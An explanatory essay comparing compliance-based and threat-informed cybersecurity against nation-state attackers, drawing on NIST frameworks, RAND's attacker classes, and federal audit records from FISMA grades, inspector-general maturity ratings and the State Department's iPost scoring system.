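# Compliance-based and threat-informed security against nation-state attackers

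## The two approaches and the adversary they are meant to stop

Compliance-based security means choosing an organisation's defences from a required list and auditing them against it. Threat-informed security means choosing and evaluating defences based on what defenders know about their likely attackers' methods. The evaluation includes simulated attacks on the organisation. Many large organisations do some of each. Practitioners disagree about how much either helps against the intelligence service of a major state, which can devote more people, money and time to a target than a criminal group can.

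Both approaches use controls, which are individual technical or procedural safeguards. Examples include multifactor login (a password plus a second proof of identity) and a rule on how long to keep logs of system activity.

### One federal system under a compliance regime

The United States government runs one of the best-documented compliance regimes. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) requires federal agencies to protect their systems with a minimum set of controls, though national security systems have their own rules. The controls come from *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has twenty families of controls, from access control to supply-chain risk.

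Agencies follow the order of work in NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), which has seven steps: prepare, categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize and monitor. One example is an imaginary agency that certifies equipment for the electricity grid and keeps manufacturers' unpublished drawings in a database.

After some preparatory work, the agency's officials rate the harm that would result from losing the database's confidentiality, its integrity (someone alters the drawings) and its availability. Suppose they choose moderate, moderate and low. The highest rating governs, so the database counts as a moderate-impact system. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) justifies this "high water mark" rule on the grounds that a compromise of one security objective usually ends up affecting the others. The rating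 depends on how much damage a loss would do, so the officials have not yet had to consider who might attack.

The rating determines the control baseline, the minimum set of controls required for a class of system. Heuristiqs' *NIST Risk Management Framework SP 800-53 Security Controls* (2022), a blog analysis, counts 149 controls and enhancements (add-ons that strengthen a control) in the low baseline, 287 in the moderate and 370 in the high. The agency then tailors its moderate baseline. It may drop a control that does not fit the system, substitute another, fill in values that NIST leaves open, or add controls. NIST lists threat information among the legitimate grounds for these changes. The agency must record its reasons for removing anything. Where many organisations share a special setting, one body can tailor a baseline for all of them and publish the additions and changes as an overlay.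 In August 2025 NIST published a concept paper on overlays for AI systems.

Engineers next put the controls in place and document how they did it. Assessors, who must be independent for a moderate system, check whether each control is correctly implemented, works as intended and produces the required outcome. Log retention illustrates the limits of this check. NIST asks an organisation to keep its logs for a period it defines, in line with its records policy, so that investigators can use them after an incident. If an agency sets that period at ninety days, an assessor can confirm that it keeps logs that long, but may never consider whether ninety days is enough to reconstruct a two-year intrusion.

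A senior official then reads the results and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. A federal system may not run without the official's written acceptance, called the authorization to operate. The agency records unrepaired weaknesses in a plan of action with milestones, and staff monitor the controls from then on. This process makes a named official answerable for the system and lets another agency rely on the assessment instead of repeating it, practical benefits that critics of compliance tend to overlook.

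NIST lists insider threats and advanced persistent threats among the conditions "not addressed in the baselines". Advanced persistent threats are skilled, well-funded intruders, often working for states, who stay inside a network for long periods. NIST advises that an organisation facing either threat will probably need additional controls from the catalogue, even if it uses the high baseline. For example, the catalogue includes red-team exercises and staff training about advanced persistent threats, but NIST assigns neither to any of its three security baselines. An agency that expects to be targeted by a foreign intelligence service but implements only the baseline controls is therefore not following NIST's recommendations, even if it passes every check.

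### The same system under a threat-informed cycle

A threat-informed team would start by asking who wants the drawings in the same database. A foreign service that plans to disrupt the grid would want them, and a criminal gang might lock them up for ransom. The team then lists how each attacker tends to work, often using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques observed in real attacks. The foreign service might send an administrator a convincing email, steal the login, move to the server that holds the drawings, and copy them out slowly enough to pass for normal traffic.

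The team chooses defences based on the list. It might give administrators hardware login keys that a fake login page cannot capture, cut the drawings server off from ordinary office machines, and set an alert for unusual copying. Skilled testers then attack the live system and try to get the drawings. Some exercises skip the break-in and start from an account inside the system, a premise called "assume breach". Suppose the email fails but the testers get in through a maintenance contractor's account, and the copying alert fires on a Saturday but nobody reads it until Monday. The agency could still pass an assessment despite both failures, since the alert exists and fires when it should. The agency fixes both, and the testers try again, because a repair may not work or may open another route. The team then repeats the cycle, using what it has since learned about the real attackers.

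*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US policy research organisation RAND, covers the planning half of such a cycle. It sorts attack operations into five classes by their resources and lists 38 attack vectors, or routes to the target. Experts judged how feasible each route was for each class, and the report then matches defences to the weakest class able to use each route. The result is a reasoned forecast of which defences an organisation needs. The report does not cover the other half of the cycle, which is testing a particular organisation with an actual attack.

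That attack can be a penetration test or a red-team exercise, which people often confuse. A penetration test is a bounded search for exploitable weaknesses in a system. *FedRAMP Penetration Test Guidance* lists weaknesses such as software flaws, insecure configurations, badly assigned privileges and risky user behaviour. A red team imitates a real attacker pursuing a goal. According to Schellman, an assessment firm, an organisation often knows that a penetration test is under way, but only a few people inside it know about a red-team exercise, which also tests whether the defenders notice and respond. In the imaginary agency, a penetration test of the database might well have found the contractor's account. It would probably have missed the unread alert, because the security staff would have expected odd traffic that weekend and had no reason to investigate it.

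### Where the approaches overlap

A compliance list can require a simulated attack. NIST includes penetration testing in its high baseline. FedRAMP, the federal programme that vets cloud services for government use, already required a penetration test, and Cloud Security Alliance's *Recommendations for Self-Managed FedRAMP Red Team Exercises* (2024) explains that a May 2023 revision added a red-team exercise. The requirement, reproduced in Cloudaware's *CA-8(2) Red Team Exercises (M)(H)*, applies at the moderate and high levels. It calls for exercises that "simulate attempts by adversaries to compromise organizational systems", but lets the organisation define them. A provider may use its own staff to run the exercise if an outside assessor vouches for the plan. Presumably, the exercise can be anything from a hard test to a formality.

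Findings from threat-informed work also make their way into compliance lists. If red teams keep getting in through contractors' accounts, someone will eventually add multifactor login for contractors to a list. NIST revises its baselines partly in response to new threats and attacks, but every change must pass a public review meant to keep the baselines stable, which slows revision. In August 2025 NIST added three new controls and enhancements to the catalogue but left the baselines unchanged, so an agency can meet its baseline without adopting any of the three.

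MITRE's *NIST 800-53 Controls to ATT&CK Mappings* connects the two vocabularies, with more than 6,300 links between controls in the catalogue and techniques that attackers use. Defenders can start from a control and look up the techniques it relates to, or start from a technique and find which controls to ask for.

The two approaches borrow heavily from each other and differ most in what counts as success. Under compliance-based security, a system succeeds if assessors find the required controls in place and working. Threat-informed security instead tests the system with people who imitate the likely attacker, and the system succeeds if they fail to reach their goal or the defenders catch them in time.

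### What a top-tier intelligence service can do

How hard it is to succeed in the threat-informed sense depends on the attacker. RAND's classes, which Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint, give a rough scale. The upper three are these:

| Class of operation | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal syndicate | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Own attack infrastructure, no access to the target |
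| Standard operation by a leading cyber power | 100, including spies and specialists in physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | State resources such as legal cover and interception of communications |
| Top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

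These are definitions, and nobody has measured them. RAND estimates that the leading states can mount more than a hundred of the standard operations a year, but only a handful of the top-priority kind. Its experts agreed much less about the capabilities of states than about those of amateurs and criminals.

Much of a state's advantage comes from capabilities it already has. An intelligence service can keep a stock of zero-days, undisclosed flaws that the vendor has not found or fixed, which leave even a fully updated system vulnerable. Criminals also find or buy zero-days, but a service that maintains and reuses its tools pays far less for each additional operation than it would cost to develop the attack from scratch. RAND therefore warns against judging a system's safety by the market price of breaking into it.

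A state can also tamper with the supply chain, altering a product before it reaches the target. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that attackers at almost every level could poison open-source software, but that tampering with hardware takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a sustained presence that amateurs lack. States also have long experience of recruiting insiders. Criminals can use bribery and extortion too, but an intelligence service employs officers to recruit insiders, and it can place its own candidate in a job and wait until that person is useful.

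The ability to wait is perhaps the hardest of these advantages to test for. According to RAND, most advanced persistent threats go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. This weakens all the public evidence about such attackers, whichever approach it seems to favour, because the record consists largely of detected operations.

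Still, a state does not always need advanced methods, and an intelligence service has little reason to use a zero-day where a leaked password would work. Of RAND's 38 attack vectors, only eight were likely feasible for states but likely infeasible for every class of attacker up to criminal syndicates. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that even the weakest class could use exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and deceptive messages, because these routes depend on mistakes by the defender.

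### Why AI developers face the choice

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. RAND cited a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and an estimated cost of half a cent or less to process a thousand tokens (about 750 words) on a finished model. A thief avoids the training cost and needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights. A developer cannot recall copied weights the way a bank can cancel stolen card numbers, and RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

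In the opinion essay *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) judges it very likely that Chinese intelligence services are targeting American AI laboratories. He also argues that secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build, so a developer has to decide what it is defending against well before it has the model that needs the defence. Private companies may use NIST's baselines voluntarily, and RAND has proposed a separate scale of Security Levels for AI developers.

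### Three claims to test

Critics of compliance claim that passing audits is weak evidence that an organisation can resist a state attacker. NIST's caveat about advanced persistent threats gives this claim some support, but a list of what the baselines omit does not show how systems that meet them fare under attack. Testing the claim requires cases in which audited organisations resisted such attacks or were breached, and some idea of whether the omitted controls would have made a difference.

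Defenders of compliance claim that baselines still remove much of the risk because they can fix ordinary failures that even amateurs can exploit. This claim could hold even if the critics are right about states, since a baseline might stop most attacks but fail against the most dangerous one. The disagreement depends on what a state does when it finds the easy routes closed. It may give up, become slower and easier to notice, or take a route that the baseline does not cover.

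Advocates of threat-informed security claim that simulated attacks measure what matters because they test the whole defence, including the people who are supposed to read the alerts. But a red team may not imitate a state closely, since it works under rules of engagement and with a small fraction of the thousand people and the years that RAND allots to a top-priority operation. A capable state could very probably get in if such a team can, but when the team fails, the organisation learns a good deal about how it would fare against weaker attackers and rather less about how it would fare against a state.

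## What auditors found in federal security programmes

Critics of compliance often cite the poor audit record of American federal agencies. Some audits found that agencies had not followed the rules, while others found serious weaknesses in the systems of agencies that had earned good marks for compliance. Only the second kind of finding is evidence against using compliance to judge security. The first is a reason to enforce the rules better, and does not show how secure an agency would be if it followed them.

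Most of the record comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, and from inspectors general. Each large agency has an inspector general, an independent watchdog who must evaluate the agency's security programme every year under FISMA. Agencies also report on their own security to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees FISMA.

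### Certified systems and weak passwords

GAO's *Information Security* (2005) examined how the 24 major agencies were carrying out the original FISMA, the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002. The 2014 Modernization Act later replaced most of that law.

According to OMB, 77 per cent of federal systems had completed "certification and accreditation" in fiscal 2004. Certification was a technical evaluation of a system's controls, and accreditation was the decision now called the authorization to operate. Seventeen of the 24 agencies reported that at least 90 per cent of their systems had completed both.

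For the same year, GAO found weak access controls at 23 of the 24 agencies. Users had chosen common words as passwords, agencies had left unused accounts open, and one agency had too many connections to the internet. Twenty-two agencies had weak controls over software changes, and fourteen did not properly divide sensitive duties among their staff. At some of those fourteen, a single person could add a fictitious user with high-level access without anyone noticing.

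The 77 per cent is a share of systems and the 23 is a number of agencies, so together they don't show that certification achieved nothing. A department with hundreds of systems is included in the 23 if auditors find guessable passwords on a few of them, and those few might be uncertified. GAO did not report how many of the weaknesses were in certified systems.

The evidence about the certification process is more useful. Inspectors general found systems that lacked a formal authorization, and others whose files were missing a security plan, a risk assessment or a contingency plan. Seven inspectors general rated their agency's process as poor. The reported percentages of systems certified were also doubtful, because agencies and their auditors disagreed about how many systems there were. Twenty agencies reported complete, accurate inventories, but only eight inspectors general agreed. If an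 agency lists 100 systems and certifies 90 of them, it reports 90 per cent. If it has overlooked another 20, the true share is 75 per cent, and nobody has assessed the overlooked systems.

The findings so far mostly show that agencies did not comply, or falsely claimed to have complied. GAO also criticised what OMB asked agencies to report. The number of agencies that said they had reviewed at least 90 per cent of their systems rose from 11 to 23 in a year, but agencies did not have to report whether reviewers had applied the guidance correctly or whether anyone had followed up the results. Agencies also reported whether they had listed their known weaknesses in a repair plan, but not how many they had repaired. GAO concluded that the measures gave "limited assurance of the quality of agency processes". An agency could therefore have accurately reported excellent figures without OMB learning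 much about its security.

GAO blamed the weaknesses on agencies' failure to put the required security programmes fully into practice. It asked OMB for better measures but did not call for the approach to be abandoned. Its review excluded national security systems, which presumably include some of the systems a foreign intelligence service would most want to enter.

### The Justice Department's A-plus

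For several years a House committee gave agencies letter grades based on their FISMA reports. Tom Davis, the Virginia Republican who had sponsored FISMA, produced the grades. The Department of Justice went from a D for 2005 in the House Government Reform Committee's *Sixth Report Card on Computer Security at Federal Departments and Agencies* (2006) to an A-plus for 2007 in the House Oversight and Government Reform Committee's *Eighth Report Card on Computer Security at Federal Departments and Agencies* (May 2008).

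The grading method made it possible for grades to rise a long way on paperwork, though real security could also have improved that much in two years. The House Oversight and Government Reform Committee's *FISMA Grades* explains the method for fiscal 2006. Committee staff awarded points for each answer that agencies and inspectors general had given to OMB's questions, up to a total of 100. An agency needed 97 for an A-plus. One question was how many of its known weaknesses an agency had entered in its repair plan. An agency that had entered half or fewer received no points, and one that had entered at least 96 per cent received full marks, even if it had not yet repaired any of them.

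In December 2008 the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG) published an audit of how the department handled weaknesses in its computers. The audit used data from 2007, roughly the period that had earned the department its A-plus. Nextgov's *Justice IG finds IT security vulnerabilities* (2008) reports that all 225 of the department's systems were accredited at the end of fiscal year 2007. The auditors also thought the department had sound procedures for finding weaknesses, but it had much more trouble fixing them. It lacked an effective way to track repairs, apply a known fix across the whole department, make sure its monthly scans reached every part of its networks, or keep an inventory of the devices connected to them.

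A department could accredit all its systems and still have an incomplete inventory of its devices. Under FISMA, a "system" is an entry in an official list, such as a case-management system, and it may run on many machines. A department can therefore assess every entry without knowing about a server that somebody plugged in years ago. If the monthly scan misses that server, nobody learns that it lacks an update, and an intruder can exploit the flaw to reach the rest of the network.

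DOJ OIG pointed out that the committee's grade "did not assess whether the Department has actually implemented these processes" and did not measure the security of the department's systems. The committee put an asterisk beside grades that it trusted to reflect an agency's ability to secure data, because financial auditors had found no significant deficiencies there. USAID, the National Science Foundation and the Social Security Administration had an asterisk beside their A-pluses, but Justice had none beside its grade.

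Of all the federal audits, the Justice Department audit gives the clearest support to the claim that compliance did not measure security, but it has limits. The department redacted most of the technical detail, although Waterman's *U.S. audit questions security of Justice Dept. computers* reports, from a footnote, that anti-virus software was often out of date. The department's chief information officer replied that the department had monitored its networks in real time since October 2007 and would finish the device inventory by the end of January 2009, so some findings may have been outdated when they appeared. The case also partly reflects non-compliance, because the department had written procedures for repairing weaknesses but had not fully carried them out.

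The auditors found these problems without a simulated attack, by checking whether the department had fixed the weaknesses it knew about, which the grade did not measure. Practitioners who already called FISMA a paperwork exercise took the audit as confirmation, and it does discredit the A-plus. It is weaker evidence against auditing in general, because an audit exposed the problem.

### Five levels of maturity

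Inspectors general later began to use a scale that gives less credit for documents alone. OMB, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the inspectors general's council developed it together, and GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) sets out its five levels:

| Level | What the inspector general finds |
|---|---|
| 1. Ad hoc | The agency has no formal policies, and staff react to problems as they arise |
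| 2. Defined | The agency has written policies but does not apply them consistently |
| 3. Consistently implemented | The agency applies its policies consistently but lacks measures of whether they work |
| 4. Managed and measurable | The agency measures whether its policies work and changes them where necessary |
| 5. Optimized | The policies are routine throughout the agency, which updates them as threats, technology and its mission change |

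For example, an agency may require staff to repair critical software flaws within thirty days. At Level 2, the rule exists but some offices ignore it. At Level 3, every office follows it. At Level 4, the agency also records how long repairs take and how often they fail, and changes the procedure if the results are bad. At Level 5, it might shorten the deadline because attackers have started to exploit new flaws sooner.

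An inspector general gives a level to each of five functions: identifying what needs protection, protecting it, detecting intrusions, responding to them, and recovering. The inspector general then judges the whole programme "effective" or "not effective", and effective normally requires Level 4. This is stricter than the congressional grade, because an agency that has only written down its policies gets no further than Level 2. An agency reaches Level 4 by measuring its own performance, and the definition does not require anyone to test its defences by attacking them. Changing threats are part of the definition only at Level 5, above the normal threshold for effective.

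In fiscal 2020, inspectors general rated seven of 23 large civilian agencies effective, compared with six in 2017, six in 2018 and five in 2019. (GAO left out the Department of Defense because its data were sensitive.) Twelve of the other sixteen agencies had at least one function at Level 2 or below, which means that they had no formal policies or did not apply them consistently. These agencies had failed to comply, so their ratings do not show that compliance is ineffective. The remaining four, Justice, Labor, Interior and Treasury, reached Level 3 or better in every function but were still rated "not effective". They applied their policies consistently but fell short on measuring whether most of them worked, which is closer to the critics' second point.

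The verdicts themselves are hard to rely on, as a few of the ratings that GAO collected show:

| Agency | Identify | Protect | Detect | Respond | Recover | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Effective |
| Department of Energy | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Effective |
| Department of the Treasury | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Not effective |
| Department of Justice | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Not effective |
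| Department of Homeland Security | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | Effective |

Energy and Treasury had the same levels, but only one was rated effective. The Environmental Protection Agency was rated effective with lower levels than Justice, which was not. This could happen because OMB encouraged inspectors general to rate a programme effective if at least three of its five functions reached Level 4, but left the decision to them. By GAO's figures, only four of the seven agencies rated effective met that test.

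GAO lists two DHS functions at Level 4, but HSToday, a news site that covers homeland security, reports that the department's inspector general counted three, enough for an effective rating. The inspector general also found systems running without an authorization to operate and known weaknesses that the department had not promptly fixed, so an effective rating evidently did not mean that an agency was following all the rules.

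GAO called the ratings imprecise and asked OMB for clearer guidance and a finer scale. OMB did not agree, saying it wanted inspectors general to be free to adapt their reviews. That position has some merit, because a small agency with little sensitive data may not need to measure everything that Treasury should. But if the reasons for a rating differ between agencies, the number of agencies rated effective is a poor measure of federal security, and a change of one or two from year to year means very little.

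Agencies' own reports were more encouraging. OMB had set ten technical targets, such as requiring every user with special privileges to log in with an identity card or another strong form of multifactor authentication. The number of agencies that reported meeting at least seven targets rose from 12 in fiscal 2018 to 20 in fiscal 2020, but the number whose programmes inspectors general rated effective rose only from six to seven. Agencies may have installed tools faster than they improved the management that inspectors general assess, or they may have overstated their progress. Only 16 of the 23 agencies reported meeting the target of a valid authorization to operate for every moderate- and high-impact system, although the authorization is mandatory.

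In the same review, GAO also interviewed the officials in charge of information technology and security at 24 agencies, this time including Defense. Those at 14 agencies said that FISMA had greatly improved their programmes, and those at the other ten said that it had moderately improved them. These officials know their programmes better than any auditor, but they were assessing their own work, and GAO asked them about the programmes' effectiveness, not about how they had held up against intruders.

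### Missed deadlines in the cloud

The newest large audit is almost entirely about non-compliance. In September 2026 the inspector general of DHS reported on a set of required safeguards for the cloud services that agencies use. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that helps to protect civilian agencies, had made the safeguards compulsory through a directive. They include multifactor login and limits on older login methods. The trade news site ExecutiveGov gives the results for 102 civilian agencies:

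| Requirement | Deadline | Agencies that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Send CISA a full inventory of cloud accounts | 21 February 2025 | 40 |
| Install the required assessment tools | 25 April 2025 | 53 |
| Adopt the safeguards | 20 June 2025 | 88 |

Only 14 of the 102 agencies met the directive's requirements on time, even after CISA had run more than 80 outreach sessions and given 17 agencies hands-on help. The other 88 include any agency that finished late, even by a week, so that figure does not show how many still lack the safeguards.

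GAO explained in 2022 that FISMA requires agencies to comply with such directives, but the inspector general found that CISA has no legal power to enforce them. CISA can write the directives, help agencies follow them, and check whether they comply. When agencies missed a deadline, CISA sent them alerts and reported the results to OMB. The inspector general made no recommendations, citing CISA's lack of enforcement power under current law.

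Most agencies had not yet carried out what was on the list, so this audit is not evidence that required lists fail to stop attackers. The list is also partly threat-informed, since CISA began the project in 2022 in response to gaps that intrusions into online software had exposed. But the audit also raises a problem for defenders of baselines, who argue that basic controls remove much of the risk. This can be true only where organisations put the controls in place. Only 14 of 102 agencies finished on time, despite a legal duty and CISA's outreach, so the benefit of a baseline may be a good deal smaller in practice than on paper.

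Audits of the Justice Department support the same conclusion, though less dramatically. DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Department of Justice's Information System Inventory Management* (June 2026) found that the department does not routinely check whether its list of systems is complete and accurate. Its components had last certified the whole list in March 2023, in response to a security breach at the US Marshals Service. Most of the errors in the records were minor, but in two cases staff had wrongly classed a system as exempt from FISMA reporting, which may have delayed the safeguards it needed.

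This differs from the 2008 failing, which was a missing inventory of devices, but both matter because assessors can check only the systems and machines they know about. CISA has run a programme since 2012 to give agencies continuous automated monitoring of their networks, but GAO reports in a recent letter to DHS that some agencies have still not fully implemented it.

### Audits and real intrusions

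None of these audits shows whether the agencies with better ratings kept intruders out. The auditors mostly examined records and tested individual controls, so they did not see how an attacker chose a route or whether the staff on duty noticed the attack.

Counts of reported incidents do not reliably show how secure agencies are. According to GAO, federal agencies reported about 31,000 security incidents a year from fiscal 2016 to fiscal 2020, with little change. The total combines web attacks with lost laptops and employees' policy violations, and an agency that gets better at detection will report more incidents even if it has become safer. In fiscal 2004, some agencies recorded fewer than ten incidents internally and others as many as 600,000, a difference that must partly reflect different ideas of what to count.

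One foreign campaign reached agencies with different ratings. Intruders broke into SolarWinds, whose network management software many agencies used, and in February 2020 began hiding malicious code in a file that later went out with the company's updates. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update, and the intruders then exploited a smaller group of valuable targets. GAO names Justice and Energy among the agencies affected. Energy's inspector general judged its programme effective for fiscal 2020, when the campaign was under way, but Justice's did not.

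Two departments are far too few to show that the ratings were worthless. Each rating also covers a whole department, while the malicious update reached only machines that ran one product. A proper test would compare many agencies that the same intruders had tried to enter, including those where they failed. Agencies cannot supply a complete list of these attempts because some went undetected.

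## The paperwork critique and the reforms it prompted

Many of those who said FISMA had become a paper exercise had worked under it. Bruce Brody held senior technology posts at the Departments of Veterans Affairs and Energy before moving to the private sector, where he felt free to criticise the law. Chickowski's *2 minutes on … Is FISMA effective?* quotes him calling it a "paperwork compliance exercise" that often had no connection with good security practice. He said most of his former colleagues agreed but feared for their careers if they spoke publicly. Alan Paller, research director of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, complained for years that agencies were spending money on reports they could have spent on fixing computers.

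Both men wanted the government to check computers directly. Brody wanted each agency's chief information officer to manage all of the agency's systems centrally with automated tools. Paller promoted a short list of priority safeguards, now called the Critical Security Controls, and software could verify most of them. Their argument was mainly about how to measure security and only partly about studying attackers.

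Philip Heneghan, head of security at the US Agency for International Development (USAID), gave an account that did not fully support either side. USAID's FISMA grade had risen from an F in 2002 to its second A-plus by the time Jackson interviewed him for *Time to focus on security, not compliance*. Asked whether a good grade meant good security, Heneghan answered "No", but added that he thought USAID's security was excellent. His office had stopped telling executives what to do and instead regularly showed them how secure their systems were, and the executives paid for repairs from their own budgets. If he was right, an agency could earn top grades as a by-product of managing its risks, though the only evidence for the excellent security was his own opinion.

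### The law and its overseers

FISMA's defenders blamed the way officials had carried it out. Graydon McKee, a security architect at the contractor Unisys who had worked with federal agencies, argued in a letter to the editor, *FISMA quandary*, that the law and NIST's guidance were sound but that OMB and GAO had encouraged agencies to tick boxes. He thought this was hard to fix because agencies would not comply unless their overseers pressed them, but the pressure made them concentrate on whatever the overseers counted.

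Tom Davis, FISMA's author, made a similar case to a Senate subcommittee in October 2009. In the hearing record, *More Security, Less Waste* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2010), he said that agencies had needed to "walk before they could run" and that written procedures were a first step. He now wanted red-team tests. He also wanted agencies to measure how long they took to detect an intruder, install an update and find the cause of a breach, none of which they could shorten by writing a better security plan.

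Other evidence at the hearing supported the defence of the statute. GAO's witness, Gregory Wilshusen, said agencies mostly collected compliance measures because OMB asked for them in its annual FISMA reports. Senator Tom Carper, who chaired the subcommittee, said agencies could move to continuous monitoring without a new law, and he blamed OMB, the agencies and Congress for the existing arrangement. FISMA already required protection in proportion to risk and periodic tests of whether controls worked, so an agency that produced only documents was not fully complying with the law.

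### Why agencies had little reason to try

The statute still depended on overseers with poor means of enforcing it. *Rethinking FISMA and Federal Information Security Policy*, a law review note (Silvers, 2006), centred its explanation on this weakness. Its main example was *Cobell v. Norton*, a lawsuit over Native American trust money whose records the Interior Department kept on its computers.

The judge found that administrators at one Interior bureau had not tried to block the source of repeated test attacks, and that nobody at another office had looked at the intrusion detection system for about 45 days. Interior had reported to OMB that 83 per cent of its systems had effective controls, but the court found many vulnerabilities that cast doubt on the department's certifications. The case therefore links serious faults to certified systems, which GAO's 2005 audit did not. However, it concerns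 only one department, and that department's opponents in court had a strong incentive to look for faults.

Silvers attributed such failures to officials' incentives. Congress had given agencies more work but no new money. Security was unglamorous, and few voters noticed whether an agency did it well. Congress tends to investigate when an interested group complains, and hardly anyone was complaining about FISMA. At least four senior officials in each agency shared responsibility, which made it hard to know whom to blame.

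OMB could cut a noncompliant agency's technology budget, but that would make the agency's computers harder to fix. OMB also could not plausibly punish nearly every large agency at once. Its other main sanction was to appoint an outsider to do the work, which an overworked official might have welcomed. Silvers drew much of this explanation from general research on bureaucracies, so it is plausible, but there is less direct evidence that officials neglected security for these reasons.

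He proposed five changes:

| Proposal | Intended effect |
|---|---|
| A federal information security "czar" within OMB | Settle what the law requires and press agencies that fall behind |
| Extra technology money for agencies that comply well or improve | Replace a threat that OMB would probably never carry out |
| Surprise inspections of agencies' systems | Catch agencies whose assurances are wrong |
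| One responsible agency for each shared system | Stop several agencies from assessing the same system |
| Private contractors for the initial security tests | Give the work to people who profit from finding faults |

The fourth proposal arose from a government charge-card programme. The State Department used Citibank's database to track purchases. Officials could not tell whether FISMA covered the database, or whether responsibility for it lay with State or with the agency that had negotiated the contract. If twelve agencies used the same bank, twelve teams might have to assess the same computers.

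Silvers mostly accepted FISMA's requirements and wanted agencies to meet them. He proposed surprise inspections and outside tests, which would have produced evidence independent of an agency's own paperwork, but he did not require either to imitate a likely attacker. He also thought contractors would search hard for problems because they hoped to win the repair work, but the same incentive could equally lead them to exaggerate what they found.

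### The State Department's daily scores

At the Senate hearing, John Streufert, the State Department's chief information security officer, brought about 2,000 pages of certification papers for a single system. Over six years, State had spent $133 million on certification and accreditation studies of 150 major systems. The reports filled 95,000 pages, at about $1,400 a page. Carper put the government-wide cost of the process at $1.3 billion a year.

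Streufert said the reports were extraordinarily accurate but out of date within days, so they could give officials a false sense of security. State had begun to supplement them with iPost, an application that gathered data from scanning tools and gave each computer points for its weaknesses, with more points meaning more risk.

*Federal Information Security*, Streufert's later testimony to a House subcommittee (2010), describes how the State Department's tools checked every connected computer and server on eight factors at least every 36 hours, and for unsafe software settings twice a month. iPost recalculated daily which problems to fix first, and senior managers received a monthly grade from A-plus to F for their part of the department. The department had also compared the controls behind the scores with how attackers were targeting it, so the programme was partly threat-informed.

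GAO reviewed iPost in 2011 and recorded its scoring rules as they stood in August 2010. By then there were ten kinds of score, including these:

| Weakness | Points |
|---|---|
| Known vulnerability | Up to 10, depending on severity |
| Missing software update | 3, 6, 9 or 10, depending on severity |
| Out-of-date anti-virus file | 6 a day after a six-day grace period |
| User password more than 60 days old | 1 for each extra day |
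| No vulnerability scan for 15 days | 5, then 1 more for each further week |

Suppose a computer in an embassy lacks one critical update, and its anti-virus file is four days past the grace period. iPost gives the computer 10 points for the missing update and 24 for the outdated file, which the administrator can remove by installing the update and refreshing the file. iPost then adds up the points for the whole embassy and adjusts the total so that managers can compare it fairly with larger and smaller posts. An administrator who wants a better grade therefore knows what to do next, which he could not have learned from a binder completed two years earlier.

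Streufert reported that in the year to July 2009, measured risk fell by 90 per cent at overseas sites and 89 per cent at domestic ones. The State Department then decided to make the same grades three times harder to earn. Nextgov's *State defends security system against GAO* (2011) reports his claim that the programme cut certification costs by more than 60 per cent. About 80 per cent of the data came from tools that the department already used to manage its computers. Streufert credited the support of senior officials and the thousands of staff who made the repairs.

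A 90 per cent fall in points is good evidence that staff fixed many of the weaknesses that iPost counted, but much weaker evidence about how many intruders got in. Over nearly the same period, the share of State's trouble tickets that recorded malicious code attacks rose from 38 to 79 per cent, according to Streufert's own figures. Such counts also rise when detection improves, so the increase does not show that iPost failed, but it is a reason not to treat the score as a measure of successful attacks. Wilshusen told the Senate hearing that he could not attest to State's data because GAO had not tested them.

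GAO tested iPost and found that it covered only Windows computers on State's main unclassified network. It did not cover the network's roughly 5,000 routers and switches, and an intruder who controlled one might threaten the computers that iPost was scoring. The scores also left out physical security and staff vetting, both of which matter against an intelligence service that recruits insiders.

GAO also doubted that the points reflected State's own risks. State started from a public severity scale that gives a flaw the same basic score wherever it occurs. Agencies can adjust the score for their own circumstances, but State's formula only spread the high and low scores further apart. A flaw on a computer with a diplomat's negotiating notes would therefore have scored the same as an identical flaw on a spare machine. Officials acknowledged that they had not fully considered threats, their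 likelihood or their probable impact. In the embassy example, the old anti-virus file counts for more than twice as much as the critical update, though a skilled attacker could well prefer to exploit the missing update.

Some of the data were also missing. GAO looked at 120 weekly vulnerability scans from 15 sites over eight weeks in the summer of 2010. Only 7 per cent of the scans reached every Windows computer at the site, and 28 per cent reached fewer than 40 per cent of them. Ten sites had at least one week in which the scanner reached none of their computers. Under the scoring rules, the penalty for missing a computer's vulnerability scans took 50 days to reach 10 points, the same as for a single flaw of the worst kind. A site could look safer than it was because the scanner had not found its problems.

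A score could also drop without any repair. State sometimes curved scores for fairness, and it could move points to another office if local staff could not fix a weakness. It also transferred responsibility for some overseas computers to domestic offices. GAO warned that a lower score did not necessarily mean lower risk.

GAO still thought iPost had improved security, because State could find and fix weaknesses much faster than when it assessed the network every three years. Of 40 officials whom GAO surveyed, 34 found iPost very or moderately helpful for identifying vulnerabilities. Their answers don't show whether it kept foreign intelligence services out.

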